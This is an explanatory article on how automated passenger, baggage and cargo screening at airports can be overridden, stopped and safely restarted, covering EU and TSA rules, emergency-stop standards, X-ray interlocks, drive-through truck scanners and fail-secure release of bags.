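# Human override and shutdown of automated security screening for passengers and cargo

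## How automated screening works and what can be overridden

Airports, ports and border posts screen people, bags, freight and travel records to keep out explosives, weapons, contraband and travellers whom an authority wants to stop. Traditionally, a trained screener looks at every X-ray image and decides. In automated screening, software does part of this work. It examines an image or a record and either clears the person, item or record to proceed or raises an alarm, which means that further examination is needed.

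Software gets some screening decisions wrong, scanners break down, conveyor belts catch sleeves, and authorities sometimes lose confidence in an algorithm they have approved. People therefore need ways to overrule the system, route someone around it, stop it, or disable one of its functions. This is harder than with most machines because a scanner is also a barrier, so switching it off either creates a queue or leaves a way past it without screening.

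### From sensor to release

Suitcases bound for the aircraft's hold show the whole chain, since they travel most of it without meeting anyone. A conveyor carries the bag into an explosives detection system (EDS), usually a computed tomography (CT) scanner, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image. An algorithm measures the objects in that image, their density for instance, and compares them with the materials it has to find. If it finds nothing, the bag rolls on towards the aircraft. If it raises an alarm, the conveyor system keeps the bag apart while a screener in another room studies the image. The screener either clears the bag from the screen or sends it to a room where staff open it. Release comes only after that. (Large airports stack several such stages, known as screening levels.)

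At Punta Gorda Airport in Florida, officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US screening agency, see a hold bag's image only when the machine flags the bag, according to Airport Improvement (2026). Nearly 95% of hold bags go through with no additional screening, and staff physically touch fewer than 1%. Officers therefore clear more than four-fifths of flagged bags from the image alone. This is one airport's account in a trade magazine, and other airports may differ.

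The numbers matter for override because a person can overrule only the decisions that reach them. At Punta Gorda, a person reviews every alarm but none of the clearances.

Body scanners use millimetre waves, which penetrate clothing, and their software marks a spot on an outline figure. Staff at Frankfurt then check the marked area and need not rescan the whole passenger, according to International Airport Review. Because the officer has only the outline to work from, settling the alarm normally takes a search. The European Commission's consolidated aviation security rules (2023) require most walk-through metal detectors to be able to signal on a set percentage of people who triggered nothing. An officer who dismissed those signals as obvious errors would be cancelling a deliberate spot check.

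*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (European Commission, 2023) ended the EU requirement for a person to check every cabin bag. A screener must still view each image from ordinary X-ray equipment, but where an airport uses explosive detection systems (EDS), either a screener views the image or automated prohibited items detection (APIDS) analyses it. The EDS algorithm looks for explosives, while APIDS software looks for weapons and other banned objects.

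Freight varies too much for one standard screening method. The European Commission requires screeners to use whichever method is most likely to find prohibited articles in that kind of consignment, and to reject or rescreen anything they cannot be reasonably sure about. Much of this screening happens away from the aircraft, at companies approved to screen cargo, known as regulated agents. The shipping documents then record the clearance and the method used, and the physical hold is replaced by a duty to protect the goods from tampering until loading. Anyone who reverses a clearance has to find both the cargo and its documents. Equipment cannot read some sealed freight, so there may be no useful machine result to reverse. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) lets carriers and agents accept such consignments only under listed conditions, including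 that they come from an approved "known consignor".

Software screens traveller records without a scanner, by comparing booking or passport data with a watch list or a set of risk rules, and raises an alarm when it finds a possible match. The airline may then hold the traveller by not issuing a boarding pass, or an officer may ask the traveller to step aside, and the examination consists of comparing identity details. A false alarm can occur simply because two people have the same name. The EU runs a similar first risk analysis on data about incoming air cargo. If a consignment is referred for extra security measures, the carrier may not load it until someone has carried them out.

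### False alarms and missed detections

A screening system raises a false alarm when it flags something harmless and misses a detection when it clears something it should have stopped. For any given scanner and algorithm, a more sensitive setting finds more threats but also flags more harmless items, such as cheese and shampoo. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little without the detection rate at the same setting. A better sensor or algorithm can reduce both errors.

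Because real threats are so rare, nearly all alarms are false, even from a very good machine. Take an invented case in which one hold bag in a million contains a bomb. The machine never misses it, and it also alarms on 5% of harmless bags, which is close to the Punta Gorda figure. A million bags then produce about 50,000 alarms, of which one is real:

P(bomb | alarm) ≈ 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.05) ≈ 1 in 50,000

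A screener who cleared every one of those alarms without looking would be wrong only once, but that mistake could be fatal. Routine overrides are dangerous because clearing an alarm is almost always the right decision, which reinforces the habit of clearing alarms without looking.

False alarms are also easier to count than missed detections. Staff identify false alarms in their daily work when they open a flagged bag and find something harmless, such as a wheel of cheese. After a missed detection, nobody opens the bag, so the operator learns of the error only if a later check catches it or an incident occurs. Airports therefore need deliberate tests to estimate missed detections.

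### Four human actions

"Override" in everyday speech covers several things that do different work in the chain.

| Action | What it reaches | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Override | One decision about one person, item or record | A human decision replaces the alarm or clearance. Sensor, algorithm and settings stay as they were. |
| Alternative screening | One person or item | Another method, such as a hand search, replaces the sensor and algorithm. The hold lasts until that method gives a result. |
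| Stopping a machine | Everything inside or waiting for that machine | Scanning and movement halt. Items caught inside have no valid result. |
| Withdrawing a function | Every machine that runs the function | The algorithm's output no longer counts anywhere. The scanner itself may keep running, with people or another method doing the missing part. |

An officer who overrides an alarm is asserting that the machine was wrong, whereas ordering alternative screening, such as a hand search, leaves that undecided. The two can look alike to people in the queue because a member of staff takes charge of the bag in both cases. An exemption is different from both because it lets someone proceed without some or all of the usual screening.

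EU law on cabin bags gives screeners more freedom to override an APIDS alarm than an explosives alarm from EDS. When APIDS raises an alarm, for example on a suspected knife, the European Commission requires staff to resolve it to the screener's satisfaction, so an officer can look at the image and conclude that the software erred. When EDS raises an explosives alarm, staff must screen the bag again by an additional method and cannot clear it by judgement alone. The exception is EDS that the airport installed before 1 July 2023 and runs without APIDS. In that case the screener may settle an explosives alarm by judgement, though an object that remains unclear still goes to further screening.

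Decisions to withdraw screening equipment are made away from the checkpoint. The European Commission grants an approval mark, the "EU Stamp", to models of equipment and can suspend it without notice if it receives information that a model falls short of its standard. After a suspension, nobody may deploy more units, but airports can keep using installed ones with compensatory measures as appropriate. If the Commission withdraws the mark, the equipment must stop operating from the recorded date. The 2023 regulation lists APIDS separately from EDS among the products that need the mark, so the Commission could presumably withdraw the mark from the software and leave the scanner it runs on approved.

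### Why "off" has no single safe meaning

When fail-safe equipment fails, it goes to the state least likely to injure people. An X-ray tube, for example, emits radiation only while it has current, so a power cut ends the exposure. Fail-secure equipment releases nothing unscreened when it fails. The EU standard for EDS, for example, requires the machine to alarm when it detects explosive material, when an item prevents it from detecting explosives, and when the contents are too dense to analyse. An unreadable bag therefore counts as suspect and stays held.

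A scanner can fail without hurting anyone and still let a weapon through. A walk-through metal detector without power, for example, raises no alarm, just as a working one raises none for an unarmed traveller. The EU rules therefore require a visual indicator showing that the detector is in operation. The indicator helps only if somebody looks at it, and it does not stop people from walking through.

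Suppose a baggage conveyor traps a worker's arm. To protect the worker, the belt must stop, and the power may also need to be cut. To maintain security, the route beyond the scanner must stay closed, and no one should mistake a partly scanned bag for a cleared one. Letting baggage continue past the stopped scanner would protect the flight schedule but defeat the screening. Worker safety and baggage security therefore need separate responses, and a design that ties both to the same switch may get one of them wrong.

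The two aims are compatible for bags but can conflict for people. If fire breaks out in a terminal, the doors on the escape route have to open, whether or not the power is on. Keeping them locked would be better for security, because unscreened people may go through them into the area reserved for screened passengers. Escape has to take priority, and staff deal with the security loss afterwards. The European Commission (2020) requires a search, as soon as possible, of those critical parts of the airport that unscreened persons have entered and could have contaminated. Leaving the path past a failed scanner open can lead to the same search, even when there is no fire to justify it.

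### How much the machines decide today

In Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*, Bruno Faviero, a co-founder of the detection-software company Synapse Technology, describes automation advancing in four stages. First, the software points out suspicious items while an operator still views every image. Next, it takes over the search for certain items entirely. Then it clears some simple bags by itself. In the last stage, it makes the first pass on all bags, and operators see only the images it cannot resolve, which he puts at under 5%. The sequence comes from a vendor and ends where a vendor would want it to, but it is useful for classifying actual deployments. Explosives screening of hold baggage at Punta Gorda is already at the last stage.

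Frankfurt's cabin-bag checkpoints look much closer to the beginning. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the airport's operator, Fraport, announced on 22 January 2026 that APIDS was running on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* describes software that marks banned items and helps staff evaluate the images, while staff make the final decision on how to deal with those items. Read strictly, that promise covers only the items the software marks. Fraport does not say whether a person also views every unmarked image, although "helps staff evaluate" suggests so.

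The law would allow less human viewing than that, and the supplier is marketing software to reduce it. In April 2026 Smiths Detection (2026), which makes Frankfurt's CT scanners, announced that its APIDS product had won certification from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which coordinates equipment testing in Europe. The company presents this as the way to "true alarm-only viewing" of cabin bags. Officers would then decide only on bags that the software had already flagged, so it would still be true that "staff make the final decisions", but their role would be much smaller.

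On 1 July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using what it calls the world's first operational AI-driven hold-baggage system. Passenger Terminal Today (2026) and International Airport Review both report that the system adds a layer of software to ECAC-certified hardware and algorithms, and that this layer can be trained further to recognise new materials, packaging and ways of hiding things. Neither reports which bags the added layer may clear without staff.

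A Dutch procurement notice on TenderNed shows that the airport chose Smiths Detection in April 2025 to supply an "SCT" hold-baggage scanner. This is probably the SDX 10080 SCT, which ADS Group's *Smiths Detection’s SDX 10080 SCT achieves ECAC EDS Standard 3.1* (2026) reports is approved for explosives detection in hold bags and air cargo. The published EU rules on hold baggage do not require a person to view every image, so the certified explosives algorithms could plausibly clear bags on their own, much as in Florida. As for the added layer, Smiths Detection's *SDX 10080 SCT* says object recognition runs in parallel with the other algorithms, and the company's hold-baggage brochure, Smiths Detection (2026), says it is for "unregulated items" such as lithium batteries, weapons and narcotics.

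The trained layer most likely adds its own alarms and does not cancel explosives alarms. EU rules support this reading because approved equipment must run the software versions listed in the Union's database, including the detection algorithm. A layer that changed the certified result with each round of training would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The reading is not certain, because both trade reports credit the new system with fewer false alarms and neither separates the effect of the added layer from that of the better scanner.

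Outsiders cannot settle such questions because the necessary figures are secret. EU regulations require EDS and APIDS to meet performance standards, but the detailed requirements are in Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005, which the European Commission has not published. Authorities share classified details with manufacturers only on a need-to-know basis. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a published detection rate would also show attackers where the gaps are. But it leaves the public with little to check. Security Today's *Frankfurt Airport Deploys Advanced Scanners at Terminal 3* (2026), for example, reports that the new body scanners keep false alarms below the regulatory limit, but gives neither the rate nor the limit. The problem extends beyond the public, as an independent assessment for the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning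 Systems* (2026) found that AI weapons detection still lacks clarity on performance and testing standards.

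## Stopping a scanner safely

The rules for stopping a scanner are public, unlike detection standards, which are largely secret. Most come from factory safety and radiation protection, because a baggage scanner is mechanically a conveyor with an X-ray source in the middle. They protect hands and limit radiation doses but barely cover what happens to an unscreened bag, so airports have to add their own rules for that.

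### From trigger to restart

A person can stop a scanner by pressing a red button, pulling a cord that runs along the conveyor, or opening a door with a safety switch. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, covers the button and the cord. Under its 2015 edition, *Safety of machinery*, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing without impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people.

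ISO also requires a design in which nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing the button, which is difficult to achieve at a checkpoint. The designers have to settle beforehand whether stopping the belt will open a way past the scanner, so that an officer who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers can stop it without wondering.

The control circuit then stops the hazards, the X-rays almost at once and the moving belt a little later. This can leave a bag half inside the scanner with an incomplete image. The control system has to treat that bag as unscreened.

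The stop must last until someone resets it by hand, and ISO forbids any reset that itself starts the machine. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), explains that a reset only permits a restart. It also allows a reset only at the place where someone triggered the stop, and each button pressed needs its own reset. With a pull cord, staff must first inspect the machinery along the cord's whole length. These precautions suit a baggage line well because the conveyor may run through a wall, and the person at the control panel may not be able to see a colleague leaning over the belt in the next room.

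Under a standards clause that a member of an engineering forum posted as *Manual reset function*, the reset should also work only if all the safeguards are operative. Pressing it while a door is still open should therefore do nothing.

Unlike a factory machine, a scanner must detect threats as well as run safely before it goes back to work. *Radiation Safety of X Ray Generators and Other Radiation Sources* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2020) recommends normally keeping a malfunctioning device out of use until engineers have corrected the problem. Written procedures should specify the tests required before it returns to use. The guide is about radiation, so an airport would have to add its own test that the scanner still detects threats.

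### Stop categories for belts and beams

Engineers sort stops into the three categories set out in IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* and a manual from the motor maker JVL define the categories the same way.

| Category | How the stop works | On a baggage belt | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
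|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motor goes off immediately | The belt coasts to rest | Yes |
| 1 | The motor stops under control, then its power goes off | The motor brakes the belt and then loses power | Yes |
| 2 | The motor stops under control and keeps its power | A routine pause while a screener studies an image | No |

ISO's 2006 edition limits emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, and the choice between them depends on the machine's risk assessment. The objection to category 2 is that a control fault could move the belt while somebody's arm is still in it.

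Category 0 sounds the safest, but it can let the belt travel further. As Schneider Electric's *Definitions* points out, the drive simply coasts. Take an invented belt that moves at 0.5 metres per second. If it coasts for one second and slows evenly, it travels:

0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.25 m

If the motor brakes the belt within 0.3 seconds, the belt travels only 7.5 cm, and the shorter distance could save a trapped hand. On a slope, a loaded belt without a mechanical brake might run backwards after the power is cut. But braking under power before cutting the supply (a category 1 stop) needs the motor and its electronics to work, while cutting the power immediately (category 0) doesn't. Designers can get some of the benefits of both by braking under power and having a timer cut the supply whether or not the braking succeeded.

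The stop categories describe moving parts, so they apply to an X-ray source only by analogy. An X-ray tube has no momentum that would call for a gradual stop, so it makes sense to cut its high voltage immediately. In a CT scanner, the tube is usually mounted on a heavy rotating ring that keeps turning for a while after the X-rays stop, but covers keep people away from it. One button can therefore trigger a category 0 stop for the beam and a category 1 stop for the belt.

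Both kinds of stop concern only the power to moving parts, so the computers that track bags can stay on, as can the lights a colleague needs to free a trapped arm. ISO also lets designers assign each button a defined section of the machinery. That section has to include the belts that feed the scanner, because otherwise they would keep pushing suitcases into it after it stopped.

Some cargo scanners use a radioactive source such as cobalt-60 or caesium-137 instead of an X-ray tube. The IAEA warns that such a source emits radiation continually, so it cannot be switched off. A shutter has to block the beam, and it should close by a spring or its own weight when the power fails.

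### Interlocks on X-ray cabinets

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger in time, so ISO allows it only as a supplement to other safeguards. On an X-ray cabinet, the main safeguard is the safety interlock, a device that prevents the machine from producing X-rays whenever any part of a person's body could get inside through a door or service panel.

The US rule, 21 CFR 1020.40 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cabinet x-ray systems* (2026), applies to carry-on baggage scanners made since April 1974. Each door needs at least two interlocks. In one of the two required interlocks, "but not both", opening the door must physically disconnect the supply to the high-voltage generator without relying on any moving part except the door. The rule probably bars using this design for both because two identical switches could fail from the same cause, such as a bent door.

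The failure of any single component must not disable more than one required interlock. Suppose, for illustration, that a door has two interlocks and each fails to act once in 1,000 openings. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million openings. But if both signals pass through one relay that sticks once in 1,000 openings, the pair is no better than a single interlock. Someone therefore needs to trace the wiring behind the two switches to check that they don't share a component.

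Redundancy can also conceal faults. When one interlock fails, the other still cuts the beam and the machine appears to work perfectly. Maintenance staff have to test each interlock separately, or they may learn of the first failure only when the second one happens. (Temporarily disabling an interlock for repairs, known as a maintenance bypass, needs controls of its own.)

After the door is closed again, X-rays resume only when someone uses the control that normally starts them. ISO requires the same separation between making a machine ready and starting it for emergency stops. Removing the operator's key must also make X-rays impossible. Two independent indicators must show when, and only when, the machine is producing X-rays, and no single component failure may disable both.

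The openings that bags travel through stay open during scanning, so they can't have doors that cut the beam. The US rule instead requires them to be shaped so that no part of the body can reach the primary beam through them. For carry-on baggage scanners, it also requires a means of ensuring that an operator is present where they can watch the openings and doors. The operator must be able to end an exposure at any time, or at least prevent the next one if each lasts under half a second. So even if software takes over reading the images, a US checkpoint scanner still needs somebody beside it who can turn the beam off.

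The Code of Federal Regulations requires additional safeguards for X-ray cabinets large enough to admit a person. Audible and visible warnings must run inside the cabinet for at least ten seconds before the first exposure after someone closes the door. The cabinet must also have a control inside that prevents or stops X-rays and that nobody outside can reset, override or bypass.

### Keeping the beam off the driver

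Truck scanners usually fall outside the cabinet rule, which excludes both X-ray tubes in shielded parts of buildings and equipment that may use portable shielding. A separate US standard, HPS's *Radiation Safety for Cargo and Vehicle Security Screening Systems* (2021), covers cargo and vehicle scanners. An international standard, IEC 62523, also covers them. iTeh's summary of it, *Radiation protection instrumentation*, lists interlocks, emergency stops and monitoring among the scanners' safety systems.

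An information card for truck drivers from the road transport association IRU (2012) describes two ways of scanning a truck. In one, the driver gets out and waits outside an exclusion zone while the scanner moves along the vehicle. In the other, the driver stays in the cab and drives through the scanner. The second is much faster, but the driver's safety depends on the beam being off as the cab passes.

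The IAEA guide describes drive-through scanning as a system in which drivers normally stay in the cab, with safety features to protect them from the main beam and from unacceptable levels of scattered radiation. Later, however, it advises against letting workers occupy vehicles during inspection except in "very unusual circumstances", and it rejects operational convenience as a reason. Taken together, these passages require anyone who wants the driver to stay in the cab to justify it specifically, and to consider that the interlocks might fail and that the same driver might pass through several times a day.

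The timing is unforgiving. Suppose a truck travels at 8 km/h and the system needs half a second to react, counting the sensor, the control logic and the beam itself:

8 km/h ≈ 2.2 m/s

2.2 m/s × 0.5 s ≈ 1.1 m

If the beam is still on for one trailer when the next truck's cab approaches, a sensor has to detect the cab early enough for the beam to shut off before the cab reaches it. The cab travels 1.1 m between detection and shutoff, so the sensor has to be at least that far in front of the beam, plus a margin. At 16 km/h the distance doubles to 2.2 m, so the designer has to use the highest speed a truck could reach there, regardless of the posted limit. A cab that has already passed could also roll back, so the far side needs another sensor at a distance calculated the same way.

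A delay in turning the beam on helps protect the driver. If the system waits until the cab has cleared the beam and then takes half a second to turn it on, a cab moving at 8 km/h is another 1.1 m away. The delay may leave a strip of cargo out of the image, but staff can rescan the truck or examine the cargo another way, whereas a dose of radiation can't be undone. If the system instead sent the signal half a second early to capture that strip, and the driver then braked to 4 km/h, the truck would cover only about 0.55 m in that time, and the last half-metre or so of the cab would still be in the beam's path when it came on. The system should therefore turn the beam on only after sensors confirm where the cab is, and never on a timer alone.

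The beam has to be off by default. It should run only while a continuous signal confirms that the cab is clear, the truck is moving at an acceptable speed and the surrounding area is empty. A cut cable or a crashed computer then ends the signal and turns the beam off. If the beam instead stayed on unless a sensor signalled danger, the system could not tell a dead sensor from an empty road, and the beam would stay on when the sensor failed.

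Speed also matters because people may be hiding in the cargo. The IAEA wants designers to allow for them, and their dose should be unlikely to exceed the limit for the public. If a truck stops halfway, the same slice of cargo stays in the beam, so the beam should shut off when the truck stops.

An emergency stop on a drive-through scanner shuts off the radiation but can't stop the truck, and the driver, who may not have noticed anything, keeps driving. The site therefore needs a signal to tell the driver what to do, and a place beyond the scanner where staff can hold a truck whose image is incomplete.

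### Exit lanes and fire doors

Doors also need a safe default. Passengers leave the secure side of a terminal through an exit lane, which nobody may use to get in. Many airports post a guard there. An automated lane replaces the guard with a short corridor, doors and sensors that detect movement in the wrong direction. If someone enters from the public side, the inner doors stay shut and an alarm calls staff. Rieder (2021), in *Recommended Security Guidelines for Airport Planning, Design, and Construction*, groups such "exit lane breach control systems" with access control and video surveillance as electronic security systems.

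These doors have to release even without power, because escape takes priority in a fire. A common solution is a magnetic lock that holds only while it has current. Such a lock is fail-safe but not fail-secure, since losing power lets people escape but also leaves the door unlocked.

People who escape from the secure side through the exit lane are going the way it normally lets them go, so their escape conflicts with security only if someone comes in against the flow. A member of staff at the public end can turn back anyone trying to enter while everybody else leaves, so the door doesn't need to be locked.

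The guard will often arrive some minutes after the doors release. Cameras and direction sensors should therefore run on backup power, so that staff can check whether anyone came in during that time. Unless they can show that nobody did, they have to search the secure side and probably screen the people inside again.

If screeners are unsure about one passenger, an airport may have to rescreen thousands of people. Schneier's *Airport Security Failure* describes a man at New York's LaGuardia Airport who walked through the metal detector and disappeared into the crowd before screeners could check his shoes. The airport evacuated the entire Delta terminal, and between 2,500 and 3,000 people had to go through screening again.

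The ISO principle about trapped people is also useful when someone is standing between two sets of powered doors and a colleague presses the emergency stop. The doors should stop closing on that person, but the stop must not lock them in.

Resetting the fire alarm shouldn't put the lane straight back into automatic operation. Somebody first has to check that the corridor is empty and that every door closes and locks, and the guard stays until that is done.

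### Power loss that nobody notices

In the cases so far, people know that something has stopped. When a walk-through metal detector loses power, they may not.

The TSA said it closed Terminal 7 of New York's John F. Kennedy Airport (JFK) for about two hours in June 2012 after finding an equipment problem, according to an Associated Press account in CBS News' *TSA screening problem forces evacuation at JFK*. People had gone through without proper screening, and the procedure in such cases is to empty the whole terminal and check everyone again. TIME's *Unplugged Metal Detector Forces Evacuation at JFK Airport* reported that the detector had been unplugged for hours and that two planes had to return so their passengers could be screened again.

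The unplugging is likely but not certain. Fox News reported it, citing unnamed sources, and the TSA would neither confirm nor deny it, according to the radio station KFYO. The agency spoke only of a "malfunction".

In *Plug It In!* (2002), Salant reported that unplugged detectors had forced evacuations in Birmingham (Alabama), Boston, Buffalo, Chicago and Los Angeles within eight days. In each case, nobody noticed until passengers had gone through. Los Angeles had to clear five terminals because people could reach any of them from the affected checkpoint. About 10,000 passengers went through security again, and around 400 flights were late.

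The government responded by fitting brackets and other devices to keep the plugs in. Brackets don't help if a circuit breaker trips or a power supply fails. A green "working" lamp covers these causes too, because it goes out when the power fails and staff can treat that as an order to stop the queue. A red "fault" lamp on the same circuit can't warn staff of a power cut, because it loses power as well. The green lamp should also light only if the detector has passed a self-test, because a detector can have power and still not detect anything.

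If a gate opens only while it receives a continuous "healthy" signal from the detector, a power cut, a broken cable or a failed self-test closes the lane even when nobody is watching the status lamp. The gate must have a separate release so that people can escape in a fire, and staff then have to guard it as they would an exit lane.

Software could also watch for too much silence, since most detectors in the EU can signal at random. Suppose a detector does so for 10% of the people who triggered nothing (an invented figure). The chance that a working detector stays silent for 50 people in a row is then at most:

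0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200

A people counter with its own power supply could raise the alarm at that point. It would be slower than a gate, but it would catch some faults that a self-test misses.

None of these devices replaces staff. Security Sales & Integration's *Security Breach at JFK Airport Lets Nearly a Dozen Passengers Go Unscreened* describes a later incident at JFK in which 11 people went through a checkpoint lane unchecked by TSA officers. Three of them had set off the metal detector. A gate that closes only when the detector fails would have stayed open, because the detector was working. The gate also has to close when the detector sounds an alarm and when no officer is on duty.

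The size of the clean-up depends largely on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If 200 people an hour use a lane, a fault that staff catch within a minute affects three or four people, while one that lasts two hours affects 400, who may be anywhere in the terminal or on a plane. After the 2002 evacuations, officials looked at partitioning concourses so that a single failed detector would no longer force the evacuation of five terminals.

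## Keeping unscreened bags and cargo from being released

When a stopped baggage line restarts, every bag on it moves again, including bags that nobody has cleared. The line therefore needs a reliable record of each bag's identity and what the scanner or screener decided about it. TSA publishes the US rules for these records in *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (version 5.0, 2015). HSToday carries a notice that version 8.0 has replaced version 7.0, with comments open until October 2023, so some of the 2015 figures may be out of date.

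### Four levels of screening

A US hold bag can go through four levels of screening, though most bags need only the first. At level 1, the EDS decides automatically. At level 2, an officer reviews the image, and at level 3, the bag is searched by hand in an inspection room. If the search can't explain the alarm, explosives specialists take over at level 4.

Level 2 has a time limit, because the bag keeps moving while the officer looks at the image. The TSA requires at least 45 seconds between the bag's exit from the scanner and the last point where the conveyor can still send it one way or the other. Small systems may allow 30 seconds. The designer can't normally buy this time by holding bags, so it has to come from the length of the belt. At an invented speed of 0.5 metres per second:

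0.5 m/s × 45 s = 22.5 m

The designers of Punta Gorda's baggage system gave officers two chances to clear a bag before it reaches the inspection room. According to Airport Improvement, most bags that pass the first diversion point turn off at the second, which leaves far fewer for manual inspection. The bags that turn off are therefore the cleared ones. A bag that nobody clears continues to the inspection room, so an officer's hesitation leads to a manual search and does not release the bag.

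Delays can occur even when the workload looks light. Airport Improvement (2026) reports that Punta Gorda handles about 400 bags an hour at its busiest and that about 5% raise an alarm. A single officer could manage the resulting 20 images an hour, or one every three minutes. But if three alarms arrive almost together and each takes 30 seconds to judge, the third decision comes after about 90 seconds, twice the guaranteed viewing time.

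The TSA's reporting list separates "queue time-out" from "operator time-out". Judging by the names, a queue time-out means no officer got to the image, while an operator time-out means an officer had it but didn't decide in time. More staff would help with queue time-outs, but operator time-outs may call for better images or training.

### Tying a decision to a bag

To keep a clearance from being applied to the wrong bag, the conveyor system gives every bag a tracking number before it reaches the scanner. The number is either the ten digits on the airline's tag or a substitute. The TSA doesn't allow a substitute number to repeat within 24 hours. The scanner receives the number along with the bag and sends its decision back under the same number.

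After that, the system has to track the bag's position. It calculates this from the belt's speed and the distance travelled, and photocells along the line confirm it. If a photocell is 4 metres further on and the belt moves at 0.5 metres per second, the bag should arrive after 8 seconds. A bag that arrives after 11 seconds may have snagged or may be a different bag.

If a bag falls behind schedule before reaching the scanner, the system can resume tracking it because there is no screening decision to lose yet. Once a bag has been scanned, the TSA requires the system to treat its security status as invalid if it arrives late, and to send it to the inspection room. If several bags have crowded into each other's expected positions, all of them go there because the system can't establish which clearance belongs to which bag.

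The conveyor system may never move a tracking number or a decision from one bag to another, or override the scanner's decision. If no decision arrives, it must record a communication error. The conveyor system therefore cannot clear a bag, and only an officer may override an alarm.

Much of the tracking depends on how bags physically move along the conveyor. Bags must be at least 12 inches (30 cm) apart when they enter the scanner. The TSA recommends slopes of no more than 12 degrees where the system tracks bags, because bags roll and slide on steeper ones. After the scanner, cleared and uncleared bags must move onto separate belts and may not mix again.

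Some newer systems drop that separation. BEUMER Group's *integrated screening with ics* describes systems that carry each bag in its own tray, which the TSA's August 2020 edition accepts as an alternative. BEUMER, which sells such systems, sees an advantage in letting cleared bags share a line with bags still waiting for a decision. The trays stop one bag from sliding into another's place. But when all the bags share a line, a bag can be misrouted without crossing from one belt to another, and more depends on the software that steers the trays.

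Comparing totals cannot replace tracking each bag. The TSA wants the conveyor's reports to agree with the scanners' counts to within 5%. At 400 bags an hour, that allows a difference of 20 bags, so the totals could be within the limit even if a bag had missed the scanner.

### Only a current clearance opens the route

The TSA's list includes the statuses below. The actions follow from its routing rules and its ban on sending uncleared bags to where staff load aircraft.

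| Status | What has happened | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | The scanner or an officer has decided that the bag may proceed | Send it towards the aircraft, as long as tracking remains unbroken |
| Alarmed | The scanner has flagged the bag and no officer has cleared it | Show an officer the image, and send the bag to the inspection room unless the officer clears it in time |
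| No decision | No usable result has come back | Send it to the inspection room |
| Operator time-out | The officer has not decided before the last diversion point | Send it to the inspection room |
| Lost in tracking | The system can't match the bag to its decision | Send it to the inspection room, even if it had a clearance earlier |
| Unscreened | The bag has had no scan, for instance because it is too big for the machine | Send it for manual screening |

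A designer might be tempted by a simpler rule that holds every alarmed bag and lets the rest go. Under that rule, a bag that never went through the scanner would travel to the aircraft, because it has no alarm on record. So would a bag whose result got lost between two computers. The safe rule has to start from the clearance:

release = cleared AND the same bag AND tracked without a break since the decision

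If any of the three is missing or unknown, the bag is not released. The absence of an alarm is not grounds for releasing it, and a clearance that was valid two minutes ago no longer counts if someone has since lifted the bag off the belt.

The drawback is that harmless bags end up in the inspection room because a tag is smudged or a belt slips. The TSA limits these invalid arrivals to 2% of all bags, or 3% where the room has a line that takes bags back for another scan. At Punta Gorda's peak, 2% would be eight bags an hour. Staff there physically handle fewer than 1% of bags, or fewer than four an hour, so a system that only just met the limit could triple their work. At an airport with poor tracking, officers would soon be under pressure to release "lost" bags without inspecting them.

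### What the TSA means by "fail-safe"

The TSA uses the term "fail-safe operation" for its protection against misrouted bags. No failure of the system or any component may let an uncleared bag reach the point where staff would load it onto a flight. This is more accurately called fail-secure operation, because its purpose is to prevent the release of bags rather than injury to people. A technician used to factory machinery could easily mistake a "fail-safe alarm" for a warning about someone's safety.

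If a diverter sticks and a flagged suitcase rolls onto the line for cleared bags, the system has to detect that the bag is on the wrong line. It then stops that conveyor and the next one, or as many as it takes to keep the bag from reaching the loading area. Stopping one belt might not be enough because the suitcase could already be lying across the joint between two belts. Lights and sounds alert staff, and they must differ from the system's other alarms.

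Someone then has to take the suitcase off by hand, which is a weak point because photocells can't track a bag while a person is carrying it. The TSA therefore wants clear markings on the sides of these conveyors and written procedures for clearing jams. Local TSA staff must be told about any jam in this part of the line so they can watch the removal and make sure each bag goes where it should.

For lines where a person operates the decision point, the guideline also allows a stricter arrangement, in which the line beyond that point stays halted except when a cleared bag has come through. If a sensor fails there, the belt should not start. A belt that runs until something detects a wrong bag is faster, but it relies on the detection working.

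These stops should be rare. The TSA's limit is 0.5% of bags, which would mean two stops an hour at 400 bags an hour. Even that seems like a lot for an alarm that staff are supposed to take seriously every time.

### An emergency stop with bags on the line

If a worker's sleeve catches in a belt just past the scanner and a colleague pulls the stop cord, the line halts with bags at every stage. The TSA requires the system to keep tracking the bags it has scanned and to retain their status, along with any decision the scanner sent before or after the stop.

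When the line stops, bags that haven't fully passed through the scanner are still unscreened and need a full scan after the restart. If a bag has already been flagged, an officer in another room can keep reviewing its image during the stop. If the officer clears the bag, it can proceed once the line runs again.

A cleared bag keeps its clearance if it stays where it stopped, but can lose it by coasting too far. The TSA requires controls that prevent any part of a bag from drifting onto the next conveyor. This is another reason to brake the belt under power.

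If the colleague lifts a cleared suitcase off the belt to free the trapped sleeve, the suitcase loses its clearance and should go to the inspection room, even though it was cleared half a minute earlier and has only moved to the floor. If the colleague puts it back in a gap on the belt instead, the system should register an added bag and send it to the inspection room.

Resetting the stop doesn't clear any bags. All of this assumes that the computer holding the records kept running. If the whole area lost power and the records were lost, even bags that had been cleared and left undisturbed would have no status.

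### Twenty bags without a status

Take a crash of that kind at an airport as busy as Punta Gorda. If bags need three minutes to get from the scanner to the last diversion point (an invented figure), the number on that stretch at peak is:

400 ÷ 60 × 3 = 20 bags

The inspection room normally receives fewer than four bags an hour, so twenty at once equal at least five hours of its ordinary work:

20 ÷ 4 = 5 hours

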